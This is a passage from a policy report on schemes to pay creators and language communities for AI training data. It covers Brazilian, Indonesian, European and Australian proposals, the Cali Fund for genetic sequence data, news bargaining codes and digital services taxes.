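The bill limits payment to authors who live in Brazil and authors whose countries give Brazilians equivalent protection. An American novelist would therefore get nothing for AI training in Brazil unless the United States adopted a similar right. The Tanzanian novelist would get nothing either, although her country has no large AI companies and has not harmed Brazilian authors.

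This condition would stop most of the money from going to the owners of English text, but it may violate the Berne Convention. Brazil could argue that payment for AI training is a new right that nobody considered when the treaty was drafted. But the treaty requires equal treatment even for rights that countries "may hereafter grant" to their own nationals, so a right isn't exempt just because it is new. The treaty also expressly allows reciprocity for the royalties that artists receive in some countries when their paintings are resold, which would hardly be necessary if countries could demand reciprocity whenever they liked.

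If the condition survived a challenge, it could encourage other countries to pass similar laws. A Kenyan law equivalent to Brazil's would entitle Kenyan authors to payment in Brazil and Brazilian authors to payment in Kenya. The United States would have less reason to pass such a law because its companies would make most of the payments, although American publishers might well want one.

The Chamber of Deputies still has to approve the bill. *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Congress's advisory council on the media was waiting for a report from the Chamber's special committee. At the council's hearing, Sérgio Branco of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro supported disclosure of training data but warned against rules that would discourage Brazilians from developing their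 own models. The bill covers much more than copyright, so a disagreement about high-risk AI systems could delay payment to songwriters.

### Indonesia's draft for news publishers

Indonesia's parliament finished a draft of a new copyright law in July 2026. The law would require technology platforms to pay for republishing news, showing previews of links to it and using it to train AI. State-supervised collecting societies would collect the royalties and distribute them to news publishers, according to Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI copyright push opens new front in war over digital content*.

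Linking AI training to previews makes political sense because publishers blame both for their falling traffic, but the link is harder to justify as payment for training data. A newspaper in Jakarta would receive royalties, while a Javanese novelist or someone who answers questions on a farming forum would not, even though a model might learn more Javanese from them than from a newspaper published in Indonesian. Unless the law required publishers to share the money with their reporters, they could also keep all of it.

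The draft would separately forbid using AI to copy a person's "distinctive style". This goes further than copyright in most countries, which doesn't protect style. The ban could help a well-known illustrator, but a batik pattern that belongs to a whole region isn't one person's style.

### Three European proposals

In 2026 the French AI company Mistral called for a European content levy that it would have to pay itself. Mistral could also benefit, because the levy would fall on its larger American competitors too and could remove the legal doubts that come with the EU's opt-out rule.

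Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) sets out such a levy in more detail. A company that trained a model on publicly available content would owe a percentage of its revenue from selling access to that model in the EU, even if the training took place elsewhere. In exchange, owners could no longer opt their publicly available content out of training, although they could still put it behind a paywall and sell licences to it.

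All the money would go into one European fund. Collecting societies would pass most of it to rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers so that publishers couldn't take everything. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects such as Wikipedia. Researchers would pay nothing, and neither would developers who release a model under an open licence, but a company that sold access to such a model would have to pay.

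The proposal does not set the rate or the size of each share. It also still has to define what counts as selling a model when a company builds one into its email program or search engine. Open Future consulted Mistral and another AI developer, Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own. Many rightsholders have opposed this kind of levy because they would give up the right to refuse. Open Future thinks that is a good exchange, because a levy applies to everyone who sells in the market, not just to companies that agree to sign a licence.

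In late November 2026 the German government suggested linking payment to what AI systems produce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, reports that companies would pay when AI-generated text, music or video competes directly with human work. For example, a company would owe something if its chatbot described a flood so fully that nobody visited the local paper's website, but presumably not if the chatbot fixed a customer's spreadsheet.

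Creators who allowed training without restrictions would receive royalties through collecting societies, and those who opted out could negotiate their own licences. This would bring the payment closer to the losses AI causes, but a displaced translator who never published anything would still have no works to claim royalties on.

The German paper doesn't give a formula for the fee or specify who would decide whether an answer competes with human work. Examining each answer would be unworkable, so a regulator would probably have to use surveys, as Kopinor does for photocopies, to estimate what share of a product's use competes with human work. Mills expects the European Commission to publish draft legislation in the first half of 2027.

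### The schemes side by side

| Scheme and status | Who pays | On what base | Who receives | Foreign authors | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's newspaper agreement, in force | National Library | 45 million kroner a year | Owners of rights in newspaper text | Paid only for text in Norwegian publications | Anyone can use the models for free |
| GPT-NL, in force | The model's developers | Half of net licence revenue | Suppliers of data | Only if they supply data | No fixed share |
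| India, working paper | Developers with commercial products | Worldwide revenue | Registered rightsholders | Would probably have to register | Nobody |
| Brazil, passed by the Senate | Commercial developers | Negotiated payments | Rightsholders | Only if they live in Brazil or their country reciprocates | Nobody |
| Indonesia, draft law | Technology platforms | Royalties, rate undecided | News publishers | Undecided | Nobody |
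| Open Future, proposal | Companies selling access to models in the EU | EU revenue | Rightsholders | Undecided | Libraries, archives, museums, public media and open knowledge projects |
| Germany, position paper | AI providers selling in the EU | Output that competes with human work | Rightsholders | Undecided | Nobody |

None of these plans pays a government for its people's language. A state could still collect as a rightsholder, for example through its broadcaster. Open Future's fund would also support public institutions for looking after material they don't own. European legislators would have to decide whether a library in Dar es Salaam could claim from that fund.

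### How much money would stay in the country

Most of the plans would pay rightsholders, and a Berne Convention member generally has to include foreign ones. How much money leaves the country then depends on how the scheme divides the payments.

Suppose India collected $100 million and divided it according to where the training text came from. If it used the server locations from the audit of the English corpus C4, about $51 million would go to America and $3.4 million would stay in India. Adding Hindi and other Indian languages would raise India's share, but probably not by much, since they make up so little of the web crawl.

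India's registration rule would change this. Few American bloggers would register their posts with an Indian society, so more of the money would stay in India. But the scheme would not be very secure, because it would keep money in the country mainly through foreigners not registering. The New York Times and the large publishers certainly would register if the sums were worth having. Foreign governments could also object that the rule is one of the formalities that the Berne Convention forbids.

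Deductions for culture are an older method. Kopinor kept 10 per cent of what it owed the German writers' society VG Wort in 2025 and gave the money to Norwegian rightsholders, because VG Wort deducts money for social and cultural purposes from its payments to Norway. Societies accept such arrangements partly because each side can do the same. American publishers would be less likely to agree to deductions by Tanzania, because Tanzania would lose little if they made deductions in return.

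Kopinor's surveys suggest a better approach, which is to count what people in the country copy. In the calculation for offices and businesses, 79 per cent of the money stayed in Norway because most of the copied material was Norwegian, even though Norwegian makes up a tiny part of the world's text. Foreign authors were treated the same as Norwegian ones, but people in Norway copied less of their work.

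A large language model's training corpus is a poor basis for such a division, because it contains text from around the world in proportions chosen by the developer. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent levy on chatbot subscriptions in Tanzania raised $120,000. If Tanzania divided this among languages according to their share of the tokens in MADLAD-400, Swahili writers worldwide would get about $12 in total.

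If Tanzania instead divided the money by the language its customers used with the chatbot, and half of them used Swahili, Swahili writers would get $60,000. A Kenyan who wrote in Swahili would qualify on the same terms as a Tanzanian, which should make the rule easier to defend under the Berne Convention than Brazil's condition. American publishers would object that much of the content in the chatbot's Swahili answers comes from English text, and the experiments on transfer between languages give this objection some support. But Kopinor pays Norwegian textbook authors without trying to trace where they learned their subjects.

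## Shared funds that pay without tracing

Kopinor can pay whole categories of authors because they own rights in the works that people copy. Nobody owns a language such as Swahili, so a fund for languages would need another reason to collect money. Governments faced a similar problem with gene sequences, which companies download free from public databases and which may come from thousands of organisms in dozens of countries. They set up the Cali Fund, which asks companies in certain industries for a small share of their income, whichever sequences they used. It is probably the closest model for an international fund to pay for training data, although it has raised almost nothing.

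### Permits and contracts for genetic resources

Until the 1990s, a drug company could collect a plant in Madagascar, make a medicine from it and owe Madagascar nothing. Many governments regarded wild plants and seeds as the common heritage of humanity. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) of 1992 instead recognized each country's sovereignty over the genetic resources on its territory, such as plants and microbes. Each country decides who may collect them, and users should share their gains fairly with the country that provided them, a duty called benefit-sharing. Almost every country has joined the convention, but the United States signed and never ratified it.

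The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 set out a procedure for applying the principle. Suppose a Danish company wants a bacterium from a Kenyan lake because its enzymes might work well in detergent. The company asks Kenya for a permit and negotiates a contract, which might promise Kenya 1 per cent of the detergent's sales. Kenya then records the permit in an international register, and the Danish authorities are supposed to check that companies in Denmark follow the rules. Ghana has no such help from abroad in enforcing its folklore law, because no treaty obliges the United States to check whether an American company got permission to use an Ananse story.

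### How sequence databases broke the model

A laboratory that reads the bacterium's DNA records it as a long string of letters. Scientists routinely put these strings, which negotiators call digital sequence information, in public databases. The Danish company can download the sequence of the enzyme's gene and pay a supplier to make the DNA. As LSE explains, researchers and companies can use genetic material this way without having the organism. The company could argue that it owes Kenya nothing, because the convention defines genetic resources as material and a computer file isn't material.

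A product can also draw on many sequences. The company might compare 5,000 related genes from 60 countries and then design an enzyme that doesn't exist in nature. Negotiating permits and contracts with all 60 would take too long, and nobody could say exactly what Kenya's share should be. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) cites sequences from hundreds of respiratory viruses as an example of data that industry has used for free. Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, since attribution methods can't reliably price a single document.

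The convention's members took up the issue in Cancún in 2016 because developing countries were worried about the spread of genetic sequences, according to *Biodiversity Convention adopts plan for benefit sharing for genetic sequences* (Hammond, 2016). In 2022 they agreed to create a single multilateral system for sharing the benefits, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog describes. They settled its main terms in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, 32 years after the convention was adopted.

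### What the Cali Fund asks companies to pay

The fund opened in February 2025. It asks companies in fields such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding for 1 per cent of their annual profit or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The 2024 decision exempts universities and public research institutes and targets companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

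The two rules produce the same payment when profit is 10 per cent of revenue. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit would owe $100 million under the profit rule but $50 million under the revenue rule. A start-up with no profit would owe nothing under the profit rule, however much it sold.

At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest for conservation in developing countries. The fund therefore pays people for looking after nature, and a country can receive money even if no company has used a sequence from its territory.

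All of this is voluntary. The decision invites governments to encourage companies to pay, through laws or incentives. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had passed or was even discussing a law to reward contributions.

### How much the fund has raised

TierraViva AI, a British firm, was the first company to pay into the Cali Fund, giving $1,000 in November 2025. The British government called this a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee, which left $997 at the end of the year.

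By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, including $5,000 from Prozomix, another British company, and $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. The largest contribution so far is tiny by the standards of the drug industry, since a company paying 0.1 per cent of revenue would give $5,000 on sales of only $5 million.

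Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Companies also worry about how the fund will spend the money and about paying twice if a country still demands its own fee. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations argues that the fund is based on inaccurate assumptions about how drug companies use sequences.

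The federation's objection to charging a company's whole revenue is reasonable, because some of the company's medicines may owe little to these databases. But *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation also called for a "radical rethink" of the rationale, which goes beyond correcting the formula.

### What countries discussed in 2026

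The convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. With a few days left, they still disagreed about whether companies should be able to pay only on products that use sequence data, according to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. They also had to decide whether to give contributors certificates straight away and whether to start paying out money.

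The conference president proposed a compromise in a draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, which still needed the conference's approval. The draft kept both rates but asked for a study of charging by product. Contributors would get certificates on a transitional basis while countries worked out the certificates' legal effect. A new working group would develop the system further before the next conference. In separate finance talks, countries agreed on criteria for a permanent way of financing nature protection after 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), but they did not immediately create the new fund that biodiverse countries have demanded since 2022.

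Under the draft, the fund could pay out before the next conference only if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. The money would then go to these recipients:

| Recipients | How they would share the money | Amount out of $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and economies in transition | Equally | $15 million |
| The same countries | More for those with lower incomes | $7.5 million |
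| The same countries | By an index of biodiversity | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | By the same country formula | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Not specified | $7.5 million |

The communities' half could go through national governments or directly to institutions that the communities choose. Direct payment would reduce the risk of a government keeping the money, although the draft also requires the arrangements to fit national law. Māori in New Zealand and Sámi in Norway would have to rely on the $7.5 million for developed countries.

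The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, wants consent as well as a share of the money. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), it warns that the system must not become another way to digitise and sell genetic resources without consent. Te Hiku Media has made much the same complaint about Māori recordings, and a fund that pays afterwards does not address it.

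### Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses

Indonesia got a better result by withholding something that companies needed. In the 2000s, countries sent flu virus samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), and the laboratories passed them to vaccine makers for free. Indonesia had many deaths from H5N1 bird flu, then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. It feared that Indonesians wouldn't be able to afford the vaccine or get enough of it.

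In early 2007 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, confirmed that the country had stopped sending flu virus samples. She argued that Indonesia had sovereign rights over viruses found there. Flu viruses change constantly, so laboratories needed new samples. The refusal was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because it could have delayed the detection of a pandemic strain.

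WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011 after four years of negotiations. A vaccine maker that wants samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses from WHO's laboratory network has to sign a contract, choosing commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as doses are produced and reserving at least 10 per cent at affordable prices.

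Together, the companies that use the laboratory network also pay half of its running costs, which WHO put at $56.5 million a year, so their share is about $28 million. Nobody has to work out which country's virus led to which vaccine. The payments go to WHO, which spends most of the money on preparing for pandemics, so Indonesia did not win a royalty for itself.

The framework's main weakness is that its definition of biological material leaves out sequence data, the same gap that led to the Cali Fund. A company that can make a vaccine from a published sequence may not need a sample, and so may not have to sign the contract for one.

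### The pandemic agreement's unfinished annex

WHO's members tried to deal with this in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. It covers sequences as well as samples, and extends to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing. They would donate at least half of that and sell WHO the rest at affordable prices.

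The members left the detailed rules to an annex, with a text due at their May 2026 meeting. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications after that, so adopting the agreement didn't oblige any manufacturer to hand over vaccines.

The negotiators have had to decide what terms a company must accept before it sees a sequence. Many developing countries wanted users to register and agree to share benefits first. Several richer countries, along with many scientists, preferred open databases because researchers need sequences quickly in an outbreak. Waiting three weeks for a signed contract could lead to deaths, but once a sequence is freely available, a company has much less reason to sign anything.

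### How far the comparison with text holds

Tanzania has no rights over Swahili equivalent to the recognised sovereign rights Kenya has over the bacteria in its lakes. But the Cali Fund doesn't depend on anyone owning a genetic sequence. Negotiators agreed on it even though many richer countries rejected the idea that the convention's rules on physical samples covered data. Governments could similarly ask AI companies to pay into a fund without deciding who owns a language.

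The origin of a sequence is usually easier to establish than the origin of a web page, because the scientist who uploads it can record where the sample came from. By contrast, researchers could identify the origin of only about a quarter of the documents in the FineWeb corpora. Even a well-labelled sequence doesn't always identify a single country of origin, because the same bacterium may live in a Kenyan lake and an Ethiopian one, just as people speak Swahili on both sides of the Kenya-Tanzania border.

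A shared fund can avoid much of this difficulty. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* lists the geographic origin of genetic resources among the Cali Fund's three criteria for sharing out money, but the interim formula in the president's draft doesn't use that criterion. A language fund could likewise pay by number of speakers or number of living languages. Papua New Guinea, with more than 800 languages, would receive a large share under the second rule, although hardly any of those languages have much text in a training corpus. Such a fund might be an excellent way to support languages, but it would be odd to call its payments compensation for data.

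The lack of a treaty is a more serious difference. When negotiators started work on sequences in 2016, nearly every government had already accepted a duty to share the benefits of genetic resources. Governments have accepted no similar duty for AI. The Berne Convention protects authors, and WIPO's members haven't agreed on a treaty for folklore. Governments that wanted a language fund would have to negotiate the duty as well as the fund. They would also need the United States to take part, since many of the leading AI companies are based there, but it never joined the biodiversity convention.

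Countries would also find it harder to withhold text than viruses. Indonesia could refuse to share its next virus sample, but AI companies already have copies of most Swahili websites. If Tanzania persuaded every local publisher to block crawlers, companies could still use Kenyan sites, old crawls and posts by Swahili speakers in London. Vaccine makers also needed new viruses regularly, whereas AI companies have less need for new Swahili text because the grammar changes little from year to year.

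News is a partial exception, because last year's training data can't include the winner of yesterday's election in Zanzibar, but many outlets will report the result. A country has more to bargain with if it holds something that nobody has published, such as 10,000 hours of radio in a language with little recorded speech. It could put the tapes in a common archive with other countries and require every commercial user to sign the same contract. Companies could then pay a share of the archive's running costs, as vaccine makers do for the flu laboratories, without anyone measuring what each tape contributed.

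AI companies seem more willing to pay than the companies the Cali Fund approached, but mainly because they face lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books. A company facing legal claims in many countries might happily pay for a certificate that settled all of them. The Cali certificates are supposed to offer something similar, if governments agree to recognise them. For text, a government would need a law that replaced authors' copyright claims with a right to payment, similar to the laws behind copyright levies, because it couldn't simply sign those claims away. Authors might reasonably object if the rate was low.

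### The Cali rates applied to OpenAI

At 0.1 per cent of revenue, OpenAI would owe about $50 million a year on sales of about $50 billion. The 1 per cent charge on profit would raise nothing in a year when OpenAI made a loss, so a fund for AI would do better to base its charge on revenue.

The drug companies' objection to paying on all their revenue is much weaker for OpenAI. A drug company may sell many medicines it developed without a sequence database, but OpenAI couldn't sell ChatGPT without training data. Even if OpenAI paid only on products that used such data, it would still owe nearly the whole amount.

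Under the Cali Fund's rules, half of the $50 million, or $25 million, would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Dividing the money by number of speakers would give Swahili about $240,000. Dividing it equally among the world's 7,000 languages would give each about $7,100, almost exactly what the Cali Fund had raised in total by October 2026. That amount would be trivial for English, but for Fijian it would pay for about 140 hours of recorded and transcribed speech at $50 an hour. Any of these payments would require OpenAI to agree to pay or a government to make it do so.

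## Collecting from foreign companies

Tanzania's parliament could pass a law requiring OpenAI to pay for Swahili text, but Tanzanian court officers can't collect the money in California. Tanzania does control access to customers in Tanzania, the tax on their spending, and any unpublished recordings. It can also try to act jointly with neighbouring countries.

### Making payment a condition of sale

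Governments often set conditions for selling foreign products in their countries, and some have started doing so for AI. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies operating there, including reports of security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Governments could also make paying for training data a condition of operating in their countries.

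The European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing this for copyright. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker rules. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

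The reach of the copyright duty is less clear. A preamble isn't binding in the way an article is, and EU copyright law is territorial. A company that trained its model in Iowa could argue that it copied nothing in Europe and so had no European copyright rule to follow. The European Commission could reply that this reading would make the duty almost useless against American companies, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

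Even on the Commission's reading, the Act doesn't require companies to pay for the content they train on. A Swahili blogger whose opt-out a company ignored could complain, but any fine would go to public funds. A company that respected her opt-out would probably leave her blog out of the training data rather than offer her a licence. The Act is more useful as a precedent, because its duties apply to selling a model rather than training it. European legislators could add a requirement that companies pay a share of their EU revenue, as Open Future proposes.

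### News payments in Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada have already tried to make American technology companies pay for local news. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 let the government designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers. If the talks failed, each side would name a price and an arbitrator would choose one of the two. This discourages extreme demands, because the arbitrator will probably choose whichever price seems more reasonable.

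Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia for about a week, and it also took down the pages of some health and emergency services. The government softened the law, and Facebook restored the news. Google and Facebook then signed deals reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year in total, without the government designating either company under the law. Facebook refused to make a deal with SBS, a public broadcaster that works in more than 60 languages. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it wouldn't renew its deals.

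Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in 2023. It applied only to platforms that made news available, so Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and owed nothing. The block was still in place during the April 2025 federal election. Canadian researchers found that news outlets lost 85 per cent of their engagement on the two platforms in the first year. Small local outlets had few other ways to reach readers.

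Google stayed and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, while officials had estimated that the law would cost it C$172 million. In return, Google got a five-year exemption from bargaining with individual publishers, starting in October 2024. A nonprofit collective divides the money, with at most 30 per cent for private broadcasters and 7 per cent for the public broadcaster, CBC.

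In early 2025, South Africa's competition authority provisionally proposed that Google pay the country's news media R300 million to R500 million a year. Google eventually agreed to a package of R688 million (about $40 million) over five years, or roughly R138 million a year, less than half the minimum proposed. Part of the package supports community media and media in local languages, so this is one of the few cases in which government pressure has led a foreign platform to fund small-language publishers.

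Australia has since tried to stop companies from avoiding payment by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada. In August 2026 its parliament passed a levy of 2.5 per cent on the local advertising revenue of Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn, unless they make deals with eight news businesses. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that the levy applies whether or not the companies carry news.

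The government wants the companies to make deals rather than pay the levy. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) describes terms under which deals worth 1.5 per cent of revenue would cancel the whole charge. A platform with A$4 billion in local advertising revenue could therefore pay the government A$100 million, or pay publishers A$60 million and deduct that from its taxable income. Deals with small publishers count for more per dollar. An earlier draft had a lower rate but a broader revenue base, and critics thought the final combination of rate and base gave platforms less reason to sign deals.

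Australia's News Bargaining Incentive doesn't cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). Adding OpenAI to the list wouldn't be enough, because a charge on advertising would miss most of the income of a company funded by subscriptions.

The design of the levy can also affect which languages AI models support. If Kenya charged AI companies for using Swahili text, they could leave Swahili out of their next models, much as Meta dropped Canadian news. Under a levy on all their Kenyan sales, leaving out Swahili would save them nothing and might lose them customers.

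### Digital taxes and American retaliation

Many governments tax platforms' local revenue instead of trying to prove what the platforms owe for content. A digital services tax applies to what a company earns from users in the country, even if the company reports its profits elsewhere. Britain's rate is 2 per cent, and France's was 3 per cent when it introduced the tax in 2019. Most of these taxes were written for search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so a government might have to amend its law to include chatbots.

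Tanzania went further in 2022, when it introduced a 2 per cent tax on what people there pay foreign companies for electronic services. In the earlier example, Tanzanians spent $12 million a year on chatbot subscriptions, so the tax would raise $240,000 a year. Tanzania wouldn't have to show that any company had trained a model on Swahili text. But the money would go to the treasury, and Swahili writers would get some of it only if parliament allocated it to them.

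The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. After France introduced its tax, the American government announced tariffs on French goods but suspended them before they took effect. Canada's 3 per cent tax covered revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would cancel it. Canada's budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

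India abolished a 6 per cent tax on online advertising in April 2025, while it was trying to avoid American tariffs. That October, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised not to make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. If other countries make similar promises that cover AI companies, they could rule out a national fund for training data before anyone has designed one.

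But retaliation isn't automatic. Britain kept its tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. Australia passed its news levy although three of the four companies it names are American. The risk is much worse for a small economy, because a levy on chatbots would raise so little there. Suppose Kenya collected $1 million a year from such a levy and the United States responded with an extra 10 per cent tariff on $500 million of Kenyan exports. The tariff would come to $50 million, and Kenyan clothing factories would probably lose orders or have to cut their prices.

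### Australia's negotiations with AI companies

Australia's talks with AI companies in 2026 are the clearest case so far of a government bargaining over permission to train. In October 2025, the Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining and began considering paid collective licences instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). The companies returned the following year and offered money.

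*AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that AI companies proposed to pay into a fund for creative workers every year and invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for a copyright exemption. Independent senator David Pocock alleged that ministers were considering at least A$50 billion of investment and about A$350 million a year for the fund. The government rejected his account as inaccurate.

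Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) describes a Treasury briefing on what Anthropic wanted. The company made a proposed US$15 billion investment conditional on clearer copyright rules. According to the briefing, it did not ask for a complete exemption, but it wanted to know what it would owe, especially to the "long tail" of small rightsholders whom it would struggle to identify and license individually.

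The A$350 million Pocock alleged is about US$243 million at the exchange rate in the Anthropic story, or nearly $9 for every Australian. By comparison, Norway's agreement, which covers only newspapers, costs about 80 cents per Norwegian. A 1 per cent levy on OpenAI's worldwide revenue would raise only about twice Pocock's figure for the entire world. If the companies were willing to pay the amount he alleged, they must have had reasons beyond the usefulness of Australian text, much of which they can copy in other countries anyway.

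AI companies also wanted somewhere to train their models. Australian copyright law makes it legally risky to train on novels in Australia, whichever country the novels come from, but it doesn't stop a company from training on Australian novels in Iowa. Companies want to build data centres in Australia because it has empty land and plenty of renewable energy. A country with just as many novels but no prospect of a large data centre would have much less to offer them.

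Creators' organisations objected to the fund. Josephine Johnston, head of the Copyright Agency, which collects copyright fees for authors and publishers, told the Australian Financial Review that the fund would leave creators dependent on future governments and "tech sector largesse". Michael Miller of News Corp thought AI companies should negotiate directly with the owners of the content, which suits a company like his but does little for little-known writers. The music society APRA AMCOS has complained that no major AI platform has asked for a licence in Australia in four years. This weakens the companies' argument that licensing is too hard, because they don't seem to have tried it.

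In July Albanese promised that no company should train on Australian work without the artist's control, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Two months later Pocock released confidential consultation papers that seemed to offer something weaker. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the two options:

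- A company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owners hadn't digitally protected.
- A company would make deals with collecting societies, which could also license work by people in the same field who weren't members, much like Norway's extended collective licence.

Under both options, creators who wanted to stay out would have to protect their work themselves. The first option would treat small creators worse, because a company could satisfy the rule by paying a few large publishers and record labels, then train on a self-published novel without paying its author. Under the second, a body could at least collect payment for non-members.

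OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of pressing governments to give up the obligation to pay "one country at a time". Anthropic nonetheless signed its first Australian data centre deal that month. Unless the law changes, it is expected to use the site to run its models rather than train them. Australia could therefore get at least part of the investment without changing its copyright law.

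Foreign rightsholders also objected. In a letter to Albanese, News Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations argued that a fund or a quota of deals would amount to the exception the government had already rejected, and would destroy a growing market for voluntary licences. Digital Creators Coalition (2026) added that the proposals would break Australia's treaty obligations. Rod Sims, who helped write the 2021 news code, warned that Australia could become a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026).

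An Australian parliamentary committee on AI issued its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee backed payment for creators, and a large law firm is exploring a class action. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Bansal (2026) thinks neither has resolved the hard question of who gets paid and who gets asked. The government had not published a draft law by early November. In *No free pass for AI*, the law firm Hamilton Locke expected one in early 2027.

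Even a generous result might do little for Australia's Indigenous communities. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, points out that copyright doesn't cover much of their cultural knowledge. Licence fees paid to rightsholders would therefore not compensate them for its use, but a fund could if the government chose to include it.

### Payment in kind

Some companies have offered communities technology, recordings or wages instead of a share of revenue. Three projects show how much the terms can vary.

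| Project | What speakers gave | What they received | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Iceland, 2023 | Volunteers' corrections of GPT-4's Icelandic | A model with better Icelandic | OpenAI owns the model |
| Google's WAXAL, 2026 | Speech in 21 African languages | Funding for local institutions and free speech data | The institutions own the data, but anyone can use it |
| Meta's Omnilingual ASR, 2025 | Speech in about 350 languages | Pay for speakers, free data and a free speech recogniser | Anyone can use the data and the models |

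Iceland's government approached OpenAI because it feared that Icelanders would switch to English if their computers couldn't handle Icelandic. About 40 volunteers, organised with the Icelandic company Miðeind, prompted GPT-4 in Icelandic, chose the best of several answers and corrected it. OpenAI used the results for further training.

Icelanders got a better product, but no ownership and no say over later models. It is also hard to tell how much the partnership achieved. In OpenAI's launch tests, GPT-4 answered 78.5 per cent of translated exam questions correctly in Swahili and 76.5 per cent in Icelandic, although Swahili speakers had no such partnership. But the volunteers worked mainly on the model's writing, which the exam didn't measure.

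Google funded WAXAL for about three years. African institutions, including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, collected more than 11,000 hours of speech, of which about 1,250 hours have transcripts. More than 7,000 volunteers took part in the University of Ghana's share. The institutions own what they collected. They did better than Iceland because they gained staff, experience and data they can build on.

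But the owners released the recordings under open licences, so they have given up most of the control that ownership normally brings. Google or any other company in California can use the Luganda recordings on the same terms as a start-up in Kampala. The institutions could still choose stricter terms, such as the NOODL licence, for their next recordings if they found another funder.

For Omnilingual ASR, Meta worked with local organisations to find native speakers and paid them for recordings, often in places with little digital text to scrape. It released speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, including 500 that no such model had covered before. Meta reports that the models get fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of the languages.

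Meta paid speakers whether or not the models ever earned anything, while most people whose text is collected by web crawls can't expect payment. But because Meta hired individuals, a community that wanted to keep its language out of the project, as Te Hiku Media did when Lionbridge was recruiting Māori speakers, has no obvious way to refuse on everyone's behalf.

For a very small language, a working speech recogniser is probably worth more than its share of any likely cash payment. By the token rule, Fijian would get about $1,000 from a $1 billion fund, which wouldn't buy much software. But a community can choose how to spend cash, and it might prefer schoolbooks. A free tool can also threaten a local developer that hoped to sell one. A community with some bargaining power could ask for both, for example paid recordings, a copy of all the data and a right to approve later uses.

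### Which countries have leverage

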